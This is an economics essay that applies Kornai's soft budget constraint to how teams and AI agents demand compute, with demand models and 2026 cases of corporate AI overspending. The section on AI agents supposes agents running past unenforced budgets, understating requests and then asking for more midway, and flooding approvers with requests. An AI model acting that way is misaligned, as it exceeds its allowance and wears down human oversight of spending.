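# Soft budget constraints and the demand for compute by AI units

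## Soft and hard budgets, and the units that request compute

An organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to pay for its overspending. The Hungarian economist János Kornai first expressed the idea in 1976 and used it to explain how state-owned firms behaved in socialist economies. *The soft budget constraint* (Kornai, 2014) argues against limiting the idea to that case and applies it to many other kinds of organization, including some in capitalist countries. It may also apply to the supply of compute, the processing time on specialised chips that AI models need to train and run. In a company or laboratory that uses a lot of AI, a central office may divide a limited stock of compute among the teams and AI agents that request it, giving each a budget. If the office always supplies the extra compute when some exceed their budgets, whoever asks next has good reason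 to treat the budget as a starting point for negotiation.

### Hungary after the reform of 1968

From the late 1940s, Hungary's central authorities gave each state firm a compulsory production plan and a quota of inputs, set prices, and allocated investment. A reform ended much of this on 1 January 1968. Firms now decided what to make, bought most inputs without quotas, and had a reason to seek profit because their workers received a share of it.

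Eleven years after the reform, Kornai (1979), in *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy*, credited it with real results, including production growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year. But he focused on the problems it had left in place, particularly what happened to firms that lost money. Practically no firm went bankrupt in the first ten years, and none failed when world market prices rose sharply, although Hungary's economy was open and the price rise hurt it. Hungarians said that the state budget "took over" the losses. To cover its losses, a firm might get a special subsidy, an exemption from tax or duty, a cheap loan, or more time to repay an old one. If the state fixed the price of its product, the price office might allow an unscheduled increase.

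A manager whose firm was in trouble could therefore change what it made and how it made it, which meant lower earnings for a while and might not work. Or he could send delegates to complain to the higher authorities, and look for allies in political organizations and government offices. Kornai noticed that begging for help undid part of the reform, because the firm put itself back, almost voluntarily, under the offices from which the reform had freed it.

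Firms gained little from success either. The state taxed away and redistributed almost two-thirds of their gross profit, partly because officials thought it unjust for workers to earn less on account of old machinery or an unfavorable official price.

Kornai and Matits (1984) measured how closely firms' profitability after state taxes and subsidies followed what they had earned before them. They used the balance sheets of all state-owned firms, 1,636 of them in 1980, to calculate what each would have earned had the state neither taxed nor subsidised it that year. They divided this "original" profit by the firm's assets and compared the result with the firm's profitability after redistribution. Across the whole economy in 1980, the correlation between the two was 0.22, where 1 would mean that they moved in step and 0 that they had no linear relationship. In industry it was about zero.

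High taxes alone cannot account for this. A flat tax on profit shrinks every firm's profit but leaves their ranking unchanged. To change the ranking, the state had to treat firms or sectors differently, and it had many ways to do so. A 1982 finance ministry study listed 228 separate elements of redistribution. In 1980, subsidies were 1.09 times the firms' total original profit, and taxes were 1.28 times. State-owned agriculture was an exception, with a correlation of 0.73. Kornai and Matits suggest that state farms had adapted to the cooperatives and private plots around them, where people did work for profit.

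Original profit was a poor guide to efficiency in an economy with so many official prices, and Kornai and Matits do not claim otherwise. The correlations are also limited because they record what the state did to firms' accounts and do not directly measure what managers expected it to do. That expectation is the important part of the definition of a soft constraint.

### What makes a constraint hard or soft

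In the ordinary economic sense, a budget constraint limits a buyer's spending to what the buyer has. If a team with budget *B* buys *x* hours on a chip at a price of *p* per hour, then *px* cannot exceed *B*.

Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, define hard and soft budget constraints using two organizations. The first must cover its spending from its revenue and whatever it started with. The second, a supporting organization, may be ready to pay all or part of the first's deficit. The constraint is hard if no such help comes and the first organization must cut back or close when the deficit persists. It is soft if a supporter stands ready to pay.

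A requesting unit is a team, an AI agent or a group of agents that asks for compute and has a budget for it. The centre is the body that grants these budgets and can cover overruns, meaning any compute a unit uses beyond its budget. A bailout is any act by which the centre covers an overrun, openly or not. A unit with a hard budget constraint must cut back or stop when its budget runs out, while a unit with a soft one expects the centre to cover the excess and acts on that expectation.

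Kornai (1986) ties the degree of softness to a subjective probability: the more likely an organization thinks it is that outside help will cover its excess spending, the softer its constraint. Kornai and Matits argue against judging softness from one firm's accounts for one year. They say it makes no sense to call firm A's constraint soft in 1978 and firm B's hard in 1980, because the expectation grows out of the long experience of a great many firms. The same holds among units that share a centre. A team that has never overspent can have a soft constraint if it has watched the centre cover other teams' overspending for years.

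A bailout can also occur without softening the constraint. Suppose that a cooling failure ruins a week of one team's work and the centre, which has never done such a thing before, pays for the week again. The constraint stays hard as long as nobody plans on a repetition. Kornai makes the same point when he writes that single bailouts do not create the syndrome, which develops once people come to expect rescue. The definition doesn't specify how many bailouts this takes, and the second or third may be enough to change what teams plan for.

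Under a soft budget constraint, a unit gets extra money because it overspent, and there is no figure at which it can be sure that it has to stop. An account with no limit is different. If the centre tells a team to use whatever it needs, the team has no budget to exceed, so it cannot overrun and the centre has nothing to rescue it from. The team may well waste compute, but the remedy would be to set a budget, because there is none to enforce more strictly. A generous budget is not soft either, nor is a budget with a fixed supplement. If the centre adds 20 per cent to every budget, whatever the unit has spent, and everybody knows it, each unit has a hard limit of 1.2*B*.

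Insurance is harder to separate from a soft budget constraint, and Kornai himself compared the state under socialism before the reform to an insurance company that covered a firm's losses in full and without conditions. But someone who buys insurance pays a premium beforehand that reflects the likely claims, and the policy lists which losses it covers and up to what sum. The taxes on profitable Hungarian firms could be seen as a kind of premium, since they helped to finance the subsidies, but they rose with a firm's success, while an insurer's charge rises with risk. The firms most likely to need rescue will often have paid the least. A centre could sell real insurance to its units, for instance by charging each of them a small part of its budget for the right to a rerun after a hardware fault. Their budget constraint would stay hard for everything the policy didn't cover.

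### Shortage and investment hunger

Kornai connected soft budget constraints with shortage, the subject of his book *Economics of Shortage* (1980). By shortage he meant a lasting condition in which buyers want more at the going price than sellers can supply, so that queues, quotas and personal connections determine who gets what. Shortage changes how both buyers and sellers behave. Labour was short in Hungary, and Kornai described a workshop manager who thinks twice before sacking a careless worker because he may not find a replacement, while the worker knows he can easily get another job. A soft constraint can contribute to shortage by making buyers less responsive to price, though Kornai claimed only that it may produce excess demand under certain conditions. Shortage also has other causes, so a long queue for chips may mean that the centre covers every overrun, that it has set its price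 too low, or only that a hardware delivery is late.

Investment hunger is Kornai's name for a near-insatiable demand for investment among units that expand without bearing the risk of loss. Managers under most systems like to expand. A private owner restrains himself because a new plant may not pay for itself and he could lose the firm. In Hungary that restraint was weak even after 1968. Central bodies allocated almost half of all investment in 1976, and firms financed only about a quarter of it wholly from their own savings. For the remaining quarter they needed a subsidy or a long-term loan, and a firm in poor financial health could get either. A firm could take on a project beyond its means without much danger, because the state would sooner or later cover the loss if construction dragged on and the machines cost more than planned. In the use of compute, the closest equivalent to investment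 is probably a long training run, or a block of chips that a team reserves for months ahead. Everyday queries to a finished model are more like electricity or raw materials.

### A centre with a fixed stock of compute

Suppose a centre controls 100,000 chip-hours a month. It may own or rent the chips, but the quantity is fixed for the month. The centre gives each of its nine requesting units a budget that buys 10,000 hours and keeps the remaining 10,000 hours in reserve. It also charges an internal price, which is what a unit pays, in money or credits, for compute that its own organization supplies. In this example, units pay in compute credits, an internal currency that they can spend only on compute. At a price of 2 credits an hour, each unit's budget is 20,000 credits.

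A unit's coverage share, written *c*, is the share of its compute bill that it expects the centre to pay in the end. One unit runs for 13,000 hours and owes 26,000 credits. Its overrun is 3,000 hours, or 6,000 credits, which the centre pays. If the unit foresaw this when it planned its work, its coverage share was 6,000 out of 26,000, or about 23 per cent. If a unit expects no help, *c* is zero, even if help then arrives.

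The reserve can absorb three such overruns. If all nine units ran for 13,000 hours, they would need 117,000, which is more than the centre has. The centre could then no longer cover an overrun by writing off credits, and would have to take hours from other units' work, make jobs wait, or rent more chips outside if it can. A government that rescues a firm with money can spread the cost over millions of taxpayers, who may hardly notice. In a centre with fixed capacity, the burden falls quickly on a few other units, although they may see only a slower queue and never learn why.

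Few bailouts of this kind would be called bailouts. The forms Kornai listed for Hungarian firms have counterparts in managing a compute budget, and most of these look like routine administration.

| Help for a Hungarian firm | A counterpart for a requesting unit |
|---|---|
| Special subsidy | Extra credits after the budget has run out |
| Price increase out of turn, to match the firm's costs | A new budget that the centre sets to match last quarter's actual use |
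| Exemption from tax or duty | A lower internal price for one unit, or a bill that the centre cancels |
| Loan on easy terms | An advance on next quarter's budget, free of charge |
| Postponed repayment | An advance that the centre renews every quarter and never collects |

Many requesting units differ from Hungarian firms in a way that affects the definitions. A Hungarian firm earned revenue by selling goods, so it was fairly clear when someone else was paying. These units sell nothing, and their whole budget is a grant from the centre. Their constraint can still be hard if the centre fixes the grant in advance and holds to it, because each hour of compute a unit uses on one job then leaves less for its other jobs. The constraint is soft if the unit expects the centre to increase the grant to match its use.

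The units that request compute also vary. A unit may be a group of people who use AI tools, such as a research team that runs experiments and writes code with an assistant. In this case, people decide to request more compute and have to explain any overrun. A unit may also be a single agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with a compute allowance and may be able to request more. Or it may be many agents that share one budget, as when one agent starts others and assigns them parts of the work. The group can then exceed its budget even if no agent has used an unusual amount.

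Applying Kornai's findings to compute requires distinguishing units that remember earlier rescues from units that don't. His evidence concerns managers, who remembered their own rescues and heard about other people's. Research teams are much like them. An agent that starts each task with no record of previous ones cannot have learned from those tasks that the centre will cover a shortfall. If it behaves as though the centre will, the cause must lie in its training, its instructions or the documents it can read.

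## How covered overruns change what a unit requests

A unit that expects the centre to pay for its overruns requests more compute and takes less notice of the price. In another 1979 paper, *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, Kornai reached both conclusions by asking what stops a firm from growing. His argument concerns factories, but a unit requesting compute faces much the same limits.

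### Three limits on a firm

A firm cannot make more than its materials, machines and workers allow, sell more than buyers will take, or spend more money than it can get. Kornai called these limits the resource, demand and budget constraints. The tightest one determines how much the firm produces, and economists say that it "binds".

Suppose a workshop has enough wood and labour for 1,000 chairs a month, money to pay for 800, and orders for 600. It makes 600, because demand is the limit. If orders rise to 1,200, the budget becomes the limit and it makes 800. If the state then offers to pay whatever the workshop cannot, it makes 1,000, the most its wood and labour allow.

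If orders fall back to 600 chairs, a workshop that lives on its sales will stop at 600, because it would lose money on every unsold chair. If the state covers its losses, the workshop can make 1,000 chairs and store the 400 it can't sell. Demand limits a firm's output through its budget, so a soft budget constraint weakens the demand constraint too. The effect was stronger in the socialist economies, because many of a firm's customers were other state firms with soft budgets, and they rarely refused to buy. Physical scarcity was then the main limit on production, and Kornai called such an economy resource-constrained. He called the capitalist economy demand-constrained, because firms there usually have spare capacity and look for buyers.

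When physical supply is the limit, a firm runs out of one part while others pile up unused. It waits or uses a worse substitute, and next time it orders early and keeps a private stock. Shortages and idle stocks can therefore exist side by side. A team with a soft compute budget may behave similarly. If the cluster has free chips but too little of the fast storage the team's job needs, it may hold on to the chips while it waits, because holding them costs it nothing.

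When Kornai applied budget constraints to firms, standard theory applied them to households and assumed that firms maximised profit within the limits of their technology. Mehrdad Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint: A Theoretical Clarification*, traces the idea to the economist Robert Clower, who held that nobody plans to buy something without also planning how to pay for it. Clower regarded this as a rule of rational planning, with exceptions such as thieves and philanthropists. Kornai extended it to firms and treated it as an empirical matter, since whether a manager plans this way depends on the institutions around him.

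One objection is that capitalist firms also spend beyond their means, because they borrow. Szego (1991) argued that a firm decides how much to invest and then finds the credit, so a hard budget constraint exists under neither capitalism nor socialism. Vahabi replies, following Nicholas Kaldor, that banks lend only as far as they can find creditworthy borrowers. A loan relaxes this month's limit, but a lender who wants his money back will ask whether the project can repay it. Kraft (1993) therefore distinguished hard from soft constraints by whether the lender seeks a profit. An advance on a unit's budget for next quarter is compatible with a hard constraint if the centre actually deducts it next quarter.

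### Why investment grows most

Without a budget limit, a firm can expand, and Kornai called its managers' wish to do so the expansion drive. Managers who believe in their work tend to think there should be more of it, and a larger firm brings them standing and influence. *A myth of soft budget constraints in socialist economies* (Popov, 2020) quotes Assar Lindbeck, who found it realistic to assume that socialist managers cared mainly about the size of production or its rate of growth. Such managers would expand until they reached a limit other than money.

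A unit whose overruns are covered has less room to inflate its requests for running inputs than for new capacity. A plant with ten furnaces can burn only so much coal, and although its manager may waste some and hoard some, storage space is limited. An eleventh furnace increases the amount the plant can burn and so justifies a request for more coal. Similarly, the number of questions that users send to a finished model limits how much compute a team can plausibly spend on answering them, but no such figure limits the size of the next model it proposes to train.

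Coal that a plant wastes shows up in the same month's accounts, but the return on an investment lies years ahead, so nobody can yet disprove the forecast. An applicant who wants approval has every reason to understate the cost and overstate the benefit, and with a soft budget he risks little by doing so. In a passage that Vahabi quotes, Kaldor described something similar in Britain during and just after the war, when the number of projects under way generally exceeded the planned volume.

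### One unit's request at different coverage shares

The literature on soft budgets has split Kornai's claim about demand into two "Kornai effects". A firm with a soft constraint demands more inputs than it would with a hard one, and it responds less to changes in input prices. A small example shows how both effects can arise from a unit's coverage share, *c*.

In this example, a unit uses *x* GPU-hours, and the work is worth 10*x* − 0.005*x*² dollars to it. A GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most AI models run. The first hour is worth about $10, and each further hour is worth a cent less than the last, because the unit does its most useful work first. At 1,000 hours, an additional hour is worth nothing. The centre charges *p* = $6 an hour.

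If the unit expects the centre to pay a share *c* of the whole bill, each hour costs the unit only (1 − *c*)*p*. It goes on requesting hours until the next one is worth no more than that:

10 − 0.01*x* = (1 − *c*)*p*, so *x* = (10 − (1 − *c*)*p*) / 0.01.

| Coverage share *c* | Unit's own cost per hour at a price of $6 | Request at $6 | Request at $8 | Value of the work at $6 | Full cost of the compute at $6 |
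|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | 400 hours | 200 hours | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| 0.5 | $3.00 | 700 hours | 600 hours | $4,550 | $4,200 |
| 0.9 | $0.60 | 940 hours | 920 hours | $4,982 | $5,640 |
| 1 | $0 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | $5,000 | $6,000 |

A unit requests more compute when more of its bill is covered. At $6 an hour, it asks for 400 hours with no coverage, 700 with half its bill covered, and 940 with nine-tenths covered. Coverage also makes the unit less responsive to price. When the price rises to $8, a unit that pays its full bill halves its request from 400 hours to 200. A unit with nine-tenths of its bill covered pays only 20 cents more per hour, and it cuts its request from 940 hours to 920.

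At that coverage share, the work is also worth less than the compute costs. The extra 540 hours add $1,782 of value and cost $3,240, a loss larger than the gain on the first 400 hours. If an hour would be worth $6 to the rest of the organization, the centre would have done better to give this unit no compute. The break-even point is a coverage share of two-thirds, at which the unit requests 800 hours and the work is worth the $4,800 that the compute costs. The unit has no reason to notice the loss, since it pays $564 for work it values at $4,982.

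The formula assumes that the unit expects the centre to pay the same share of every hour. Many centres instead pay nothing until the unit has spent its budget, and everything after that. Suppose the unit has a budget of $2,400, enough for 400 hours at $6, and is sure that the centre will write off any overrun. Every hour after the 400th is then free to the unit, so it runs for 1,000. The bill is $6,000, of which the centre pays $3,600, a coverage share of 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula would give only 760 hours. Raising the price to $8 wouldn't reduce the request, because the budget would run out after 300 hours and every later hour would still be free. Demand depends on how much of the *next* hour the unit expects to pay for, which an average over the whole bill can hide.

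A team may also use more compute without getting more results. Suppose it can get a result in 600 hours with its current code, or in 400 if an engineer first spends a week improving the code, at a cost of $1,000. At $6 an hour, the improvement saves $1,200 of compute, so a team that pays its own compute bill will make it. If the centre pays nine-tenths of the bill, the team saves only $120 and will not make it. Vahabi's diagrams separate losses of this sort into those from using a worse method and those from choosing the wrong mix of inputs for a given method. Covered compute encourages both when the team still pays for its engineers' time.

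### When the two effects hold

In the example, the coverage share was certain and applied whether the work succeeded or failed. Real bailouts usually follow a loss, and economists who formalized Kornai's argument built their models around that. In the models Goldfeld and Quandt published from 1988 on, a firm chooses its inputs before it knows how much its output will earn, and receives a subsidy if it makes a loss. The size of the subsidy depends partly on how much the firm spends on lobbying. They found that a soft constraint can increase the demand for inputs. But when they let costs vary as well as revenue, in 1993, the model could have several equilibria, and the effect of bailouts on demand depended on the firm's technology, how uncertain costs and revenue were, and whether the two moved together.

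Magee and Quandt (1994), in *The Kornai Effect with Partial Bailouts and Taxes*, studied firms that receive a subsidy for part of their losses and pay tax on part of their profits. They found the first Kornai effect more often when the subsidy rate was higher, the tax rate was lower and uncertainty was greater.

A simple gamble makes the reasons visible. Suppose that the unit's work fails half the time and is then worth nothing, and that when it succeeds it is worth 20*x* − 0.01*x*². On average this is the same 10*x* − 0.005*x*² as before, so without any help a unit that doesn't mind risk still requests 400 hours at $6. Now let the centre pay a share *s* of the bill when the work fails, and take a share *t* of the net gain when it succeeds. The request becomes

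*x* = (14 − 6(1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*)) / 0.02.

If the centre pays the whole bill after a failure and takes nothing after a success, the unit requests 700 hours, the same as with a coverage share of 0.5, because it expects to pay half the time. If the centre pays half the bill after a failure, the unit requests 550 hours. If the centre also takes half the gain from a success, the request returns to 400, because the unit's losses and gains are both halved and the balance between them is unchanged. If the centre took half the gains and covered only a quarter of the losses, the request would fall to 250. The request therefore rises only when the centre covers a larger share of losses than it takes of gains.

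The promise to cover losses changes what a unit requests only when the outcome is uncertain. If the work always earned its average value, a unit that requested 400 hours would make a profit every time, and the promise would not change its plans. Magee and Quandt also found that the effect was small in absolute terms when shocks to cost and revenue were strongly and positively correlated. A firm whose costs rise mostly in years when it earns more has fewer losses to cover.

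A firm may not know what share of its loss the state will pay, or may be able to influence that share. In *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995), Pun gives conditions under which the first effect appears when the subsidy rate is fixed, random, or both random and dependent on what happens within the model. Vahabi notes that other models compare a firm that can expect a bailout with one that can't, while Pun asks whether demand keeps rising as the constraint becomes softer. Pun's question is more useful for a centre that already covers some overruns and is thinking of covering more.

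Prell (1996) examined both Kornai effects in one model. According to Vahabi, the first held for every standard production function with diminishing returns, where each further unit of an input adds less output than the last. The second needed more than diminishing returns, but it held when the extra output from an input falls in a straight line, as value does in the GPU example. In that example, the unit with a coverage share of 0.9 responds less to price, both in hours and in percentages.

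The second Kornai effect can disappear if the value curve has a different shape. Suppose the work done with *x* hours is worth 240√*x* dollars, so that each further hour adds less value but always adds some. At $6 an hour, a unit with no coverage again requests 400 hours, and a unit with half its bill covered requests 1,600. If the price rises to $8, the requests fall to 225 and 900. Both units cut their requests by 44 per cent, so the second effect is absent, even though the covered unit gives up four times as many hours. The first effect is very large, because coverage quadruples the request at either price.

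Prell traced the difference to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Below 1, firms with soft constraints respond less to price in percentage terms, as Kornai claimed, and above 1 they respond more. The reason is easiest to see when the unit's other inputs are fixed. If compute easily replaces inputs such as engineers' time, cheap compute takes over a growing share of the work, and a given change in price matters more as that share grows. If compute is a poor substitute, more of it soon stops helping, and the unit's demand barely responds to price. Kornai's claim is therefore a reasonable expectation for many kinds of work, but it may not hold for a unit that can use compute in place of almost everything else.

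In all of these models, the firm works out its best choice, but Kornai did not think that managers under a soft constraint behaved this way. Vahabi stresses this mismatch. Kornai thought such a manager wanted above all to keep his firm going, and in a 1983 model with Jörgen Weibull he used Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough. Goldfeld and Quandt conceded that their profit-maximising firm was not Kornai's. A team that satisfices might ask for last quarter's hours plus a tenth, and then it would not change its request in response to the price or a small change in coverage until something went wrong. The formulas are therefore better evidence of whether coverage raises or lowers demand than of how many hours a particular team will request.

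### When only some units can expect help

Popov argues that soft budget constraints were not pervasive under socialism. If the state had covered everybody's losses, he says, it would have run large deficits and caused high inflation. But the Soviet budget deficit was only 1 to 2 per cent of GDP between 1980 and 1985, and he estimates that inflation, including hidden inflation that shows up as shortages, was below 5 per cent a year until 1987. Subsidies were large, at 13.7 per cent of national product in 1989, but most went to food and farming. He concludes that the state favoured some industries at the expense of others, as many governments do.

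His figures do not establish what managers expected. A state can balance its budget and still rescue every failing firm if it taxes successful firms enough. In 1980 the Hungarian state took more from firms in taxes than it paid out to them. A centre with a fixed stock of chips can't run a deficit in hours, however soft its budgets are. But Popov's point about selection matters for a centre, because coverage shares may differ widely between its units. With hard budgets, two units with the demand from the first example together request 800 hours at $6. If one comes to expect the centre to pay nine-tenths of its bill, that unit alone requests 940 hours.

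Price can still limit demand from those who pay for themselves. Stanisław Gomulka objected to Kornai in 1985 that high enough prices would have ended any shortage of consumer goods, and Kornai held that households had hard budgets. But when some units have hard budgets and others have soft ones, a higher internal price will mostly push out the units with hard budgets, regardless of how valuable their work is.

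### What makes demand almost insatiable

In the first example, the unit requests at most 1,000 hours, even when compute is free, because more hours would be of no value to it. That is two and a half times what it requests when it pays in full, so a lot of compute is wasted. But Kornai described investment hunger as almost insatiable, and demand that stops at 1,000 hours doesn't fit that description.

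The ceiling applies to one piece of work, and a unit can propose others. Suppose a team is considering a $6,000 training run that has a one-in-three chance of producing something worth $9,000 and otherwise produces nothing. The run returns $3,000 on average, so a team that had to pay for it would expect to lose $3,000 and would drop the idea. If the team instead expects the centre to pay the whole bill after a failure, it gains $3,000 when the run succeeds and loses nothing when it fails. Its expected gain is then $1,000, while the centre expects to pay $4,000.

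Each further idea with the same odds is just as attractive to the team as the first. Diminishing returns within each project don't limit the number of projects, so total demand can grow until the team runs out of ideas or people to write proposals, or the centre runs out of chips. Under a hard budget, the team would not have requested compute for even the first of these runs.

*Kornai Goes to Kenya* applies the same reasoning to land reform, where the World Bank and other development organizations support governments that turn land into private property. In its account, a government has reason to privatize land even where this does the country more harm than good, because outsiders bear part of the cost. The paper uses Kenya as an illustration, and one country cannot show how common the problem is. But this is the kind of demand Kornai had in mind, in which a government with outside support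 starts a project it might never have started with its own money.

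## What carries over when the requesting unit is an AI system

Kornai's explanation of why covering overruns raises demand relies on three facts about Hungarian managers. They wanted their firms to grow and survive, expected the state to rescue them, and were free to ask the authorities for more. All three conditions usually hold for a team of people that uses AI tools, but they may not hold for an AI agent, which can also overspend for reasons unrelated to rescue.

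### The wish to expand

An agent usually has a task that more compute often helps it finish, even though it has no career or prestige to gain from a larger budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to work within budgets, then measured what they did when nothing cut them off. Higher spending generally went with more solved tasks. However, they cite an earlier result in which giving a search agent a larger allowance of searches did not by itself improve its performance.

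An agent with a single task that it can finish demands less than Kornai's managers, because it has no use for more compute once it is done. Investment hunger requires an open-ended objective. Finding as many security flaws as possible in a large program can use almost any amount of compute, as can continually improving a model's test score. The hunger may also come from the people in charge, who can start another agent as soon as the last one stops.

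The agent's objective may leave out cost. Suppose that training rewards an agent with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, whatever it spent. The agent then gains from any further hour that raises its chance of success, however slightly. In the earlier GPU example, it would use 1,000 hours whether the price was $6 or $8, like a unit with a coverage share of 1. Unlike that unit, the agent has no belief about who will pay. If the centre announced that it would never cover another overrun, a Hungarian manager would change his plans, but the agent would keep requesting the same amount because its objective doesn't include cost.

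Training can also produce a habit of overspending by accident. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The usual version adjusts for length, which spreads the penalty for failure more thinly over a long attempt than over a short one. Because this can make failed attempts longer, Lamb and colleagues used a variant without the adjustment. An agent with that habit would waste compute on hopeless tasks even if it wasn't seeking a bigger budget.

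The survival motive also has to be restated for AI systems. A manager fears that his firm will close, whereas an agent that runs out of budget leaves its task unfinished. That is enough reason for the agent to keep going, even if it does not value its own continuation.

### The expectation of rescue

It is hard to know what an agent expects, so it is safer to define the expectation by the agent's behaviour. For budgeting purposes, an agent expects coverage if it requests more when it has evidence that the centre pays and less when it learns that the centre has stopped. The habits just described are not expectations in this sense, because they would persist however the centre behaved.

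An agent could learn this expectation in training if its requests for more always succeeded there. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes plenty about managers who pad their budgets, and an agent might imitate them. Both ideas are speculative, but either would explain an agent that bargained over its first budget.

An agent can also learn to expect bailouts more directly, from a record of past requests. If it can read a log showing that the centre approved 38 of 40 earlier requests for extra compute, it has better information than most Hungarian managers had, since they relied on their own experience and on gossip. If hundreds of agents read the same log, a single bailout could change the requests of all of them within a day. The centre can withhold the log, an option Hungary's ministries lacked.

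The expectation may also lie with the people who run the agent, since they know how the centre treated them last year, and they write the instructions and choose the settings. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Branden Jenkins, the head of a software company, describes a wallet of tokens that he had set to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. (Tokens are the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models.) At dinner one weekend he discovered that his coding session had cost $1,000. The agent had requested nothing and needed no view about who would pay, because Jenkins had settled that in advance by giving the account, in effect, no limit. His staff did have limits and had to ask for approval to exceed them, so their budgets could be soft in Kornai's sense, but his could not.

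### Freedom to ask for more

A Hungarian manager could always send a delegation to the ministry to ask for more, but an AI agent can ask only if its designers give it a way, such as a tool for submitting requests or a means of messaging a person. Otherwise it can stop at its limit or, if nothing enforces the limit, run past it. An overrun may produce the same bill as a negotiated increase, but it involves no bargaining.

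An agent that can request more compute could use some of the tactics that Kornai's managers used. It could ask for too little at first, then ask for more when the work is half done and stopping would waste it. It could also ask far more often. A delegation takes days to prepare, but an agent can submit a request every few minutes, and the person who has to answer may start approving them unread.

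People can get round a budget without requesting more by moving work to something the budget doesn't count. International Business Times UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* reports on research by SemiAnalysis, which spoke to more than 50 corporate customers. Some of their workers used Microsoft 365 Copilot for early drafts because it did not draw on their token budgets, and saved paid tools such as Claude for harder work. That may be what the company wanted, if Copilot costs it nothing extra.

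The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained did something comparable. When their budget was set in steps, several of them made about 1.9 calls to outside software per step if they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 if they had 32. The prompts had advised all the agents to combine calls, so this was good use of a tight budget. But a centre that pays by the call and sets budgets in steps will have less control over its bill than it expects.

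### How companies overspent in 2026

The best evidence about people comes from companies that spent far more on AI tools in 2026 than they had planned. Employees may overspend because nobody has set a limit, because they gain from the usage itself, or because they expect someone to bail them out when they exceed their limit. Only the expectation of a bailout makes a budget constraint soft, and most of the well-known cases involve the other two causes.

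A reward for usage leaves a distinctive trace. Suppose the unit in the GPU example earns a reward worth *r* dollars for each hour it uses. Its request becomes

*x* = (10 + *r* − (1 − *c*)*p*) / 0.01.

With no coverage and a price of $6, a reward of $1 raises the request from 400 hours to 500, just as a price cut of $1 would. If the centre pays the whole bill, the unit requests 1,000 hours without the reward and 1,100 with it. Beyond 1,000 hours, more compute adds nothing to the work. Free compute therefore leads to low-value use, and adding a reward can lead the unit to request hours that have no value.

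Both kinds of use appeared in 2026. Mint's *When AI costs spiral* relays a technology chief's complaint that employees were checking the weather with the company's AI models, as one would expect of people who pay nothing to use them. At Amazon, a leaderboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their activity on the company's AI coding platform, and workers began to give agents needless tasks, apparently to climb the rankings. Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in their performance reviews, but according to Mint, several workers believed that managers were watching the figures anyway. Their belief affected their behaviour more than the official rule did, just as a firm's belief about whether the state will rescue it affects its behaviour more than the state's promise not to.

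A Meta employee created the company's leaderboard and called it "Claudeconomics". It listed the 250 heaviest users, some of whom competed for titles such as "Token Legend" and reportedly left agents running for hours to use up more tokens. According to International Business Times UK's account of the SemiAnalysis research, Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard came down two days after the news site The Information wrote about it. Landymore points out in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta also took AI use into account in performance reviews, which gave employees an official reason to use more. An agent left running to raise its owner's rank is evidence of a badly chosen reward, but it provides very little evidence about whether anybody expected a bailout.

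Uber is a harder case. Its chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for the whole of 2026. *Uber imposes $1,500 monthly AI spending limit on employees amid rising costs* (People Matters) reports that the budget lasted four months, while *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports one quarter. Uber had rewarded usage by encouraging employees to use the tools and ranking them on leaderboards, and it apparently had no individual limits until it introduced them after the overrun. Somebody covered that overrun, because Uber kept paying for AI after the annual budget was gone. Whether anyone had counted on this in January is unknown. A forecast that was too low, for tools whose use was growing fast, would have produced the same result.

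The later limit is $1,500 a month per employee for each AI coding tool (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*), so an employee with two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Employees can track their usage on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the limit.

Uber says that its total AI spending has been stable since April, although weekly requests from agents grew 9.4 times between February and late August. The cost of 1,000 requests to the same model fell by nearly 34 per cent from its April peak. With that saving, the same money buys only about one and a half times as many requests, so cheaper models must have taken on much of the work unless most of the growth came before April. According to Mills, Uber's changes include sending small tasks to cheaper models, capping the length of interactive sessions, and showing engineers the running cost of a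 session as they work. Nobody had much reason to look for these savings while compute seemed free. But Uber made the changes at around the same time as it introduced the limits, and the figures are its own, so they can't show how much the limits contributed.

The largest reported figure is also the least certain. In May, an AI consultant told the news site Axios that an unnamed client had spent $500 million on Claude in one month. Futurism's *Unfortunate Company Accidentally Blows Half a Billion Dollars on Claude* quotes the explanation, "failing to put usage limits on Claude licenses for employees." The claim comes from one person, and its repetition in other outlets does not corroborate it. If it is accurate, the company had no limit, so a stricter attitude to overruns would have made no difference.

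A smaller episode at Amazon comes closer to what Kornai described, because the project had a budget. It used one of Anthropic's Claude models to match information about authors with product listings, and it failed after costing $1.8 million. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project overshot its budget by 860 per cent, which implies a budget of roughly $190,000. Amazon did not notice for five months, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). This was hardly a bailout in the usual sense, because nobody can decide to rescue a project without knowing that it is in trouble. Still, the overrun was funded, and a team that hears about it may conclude that it can overspend for months before anyone looks. That expectation has much the same effect on the next request as expecting the budget to be topped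 up.

Overruns on AI projects appear to be common. In a survey that Lichtenberg cites, WitnessAI, which sells security software for AI, reported that 68 per cent of American companies had seen at least some AI projects run over budget in the past year, and that a third said this happened "mostly or always". People can plan on an overrun that happens almost every time, but the survey figures don't show whether they did.

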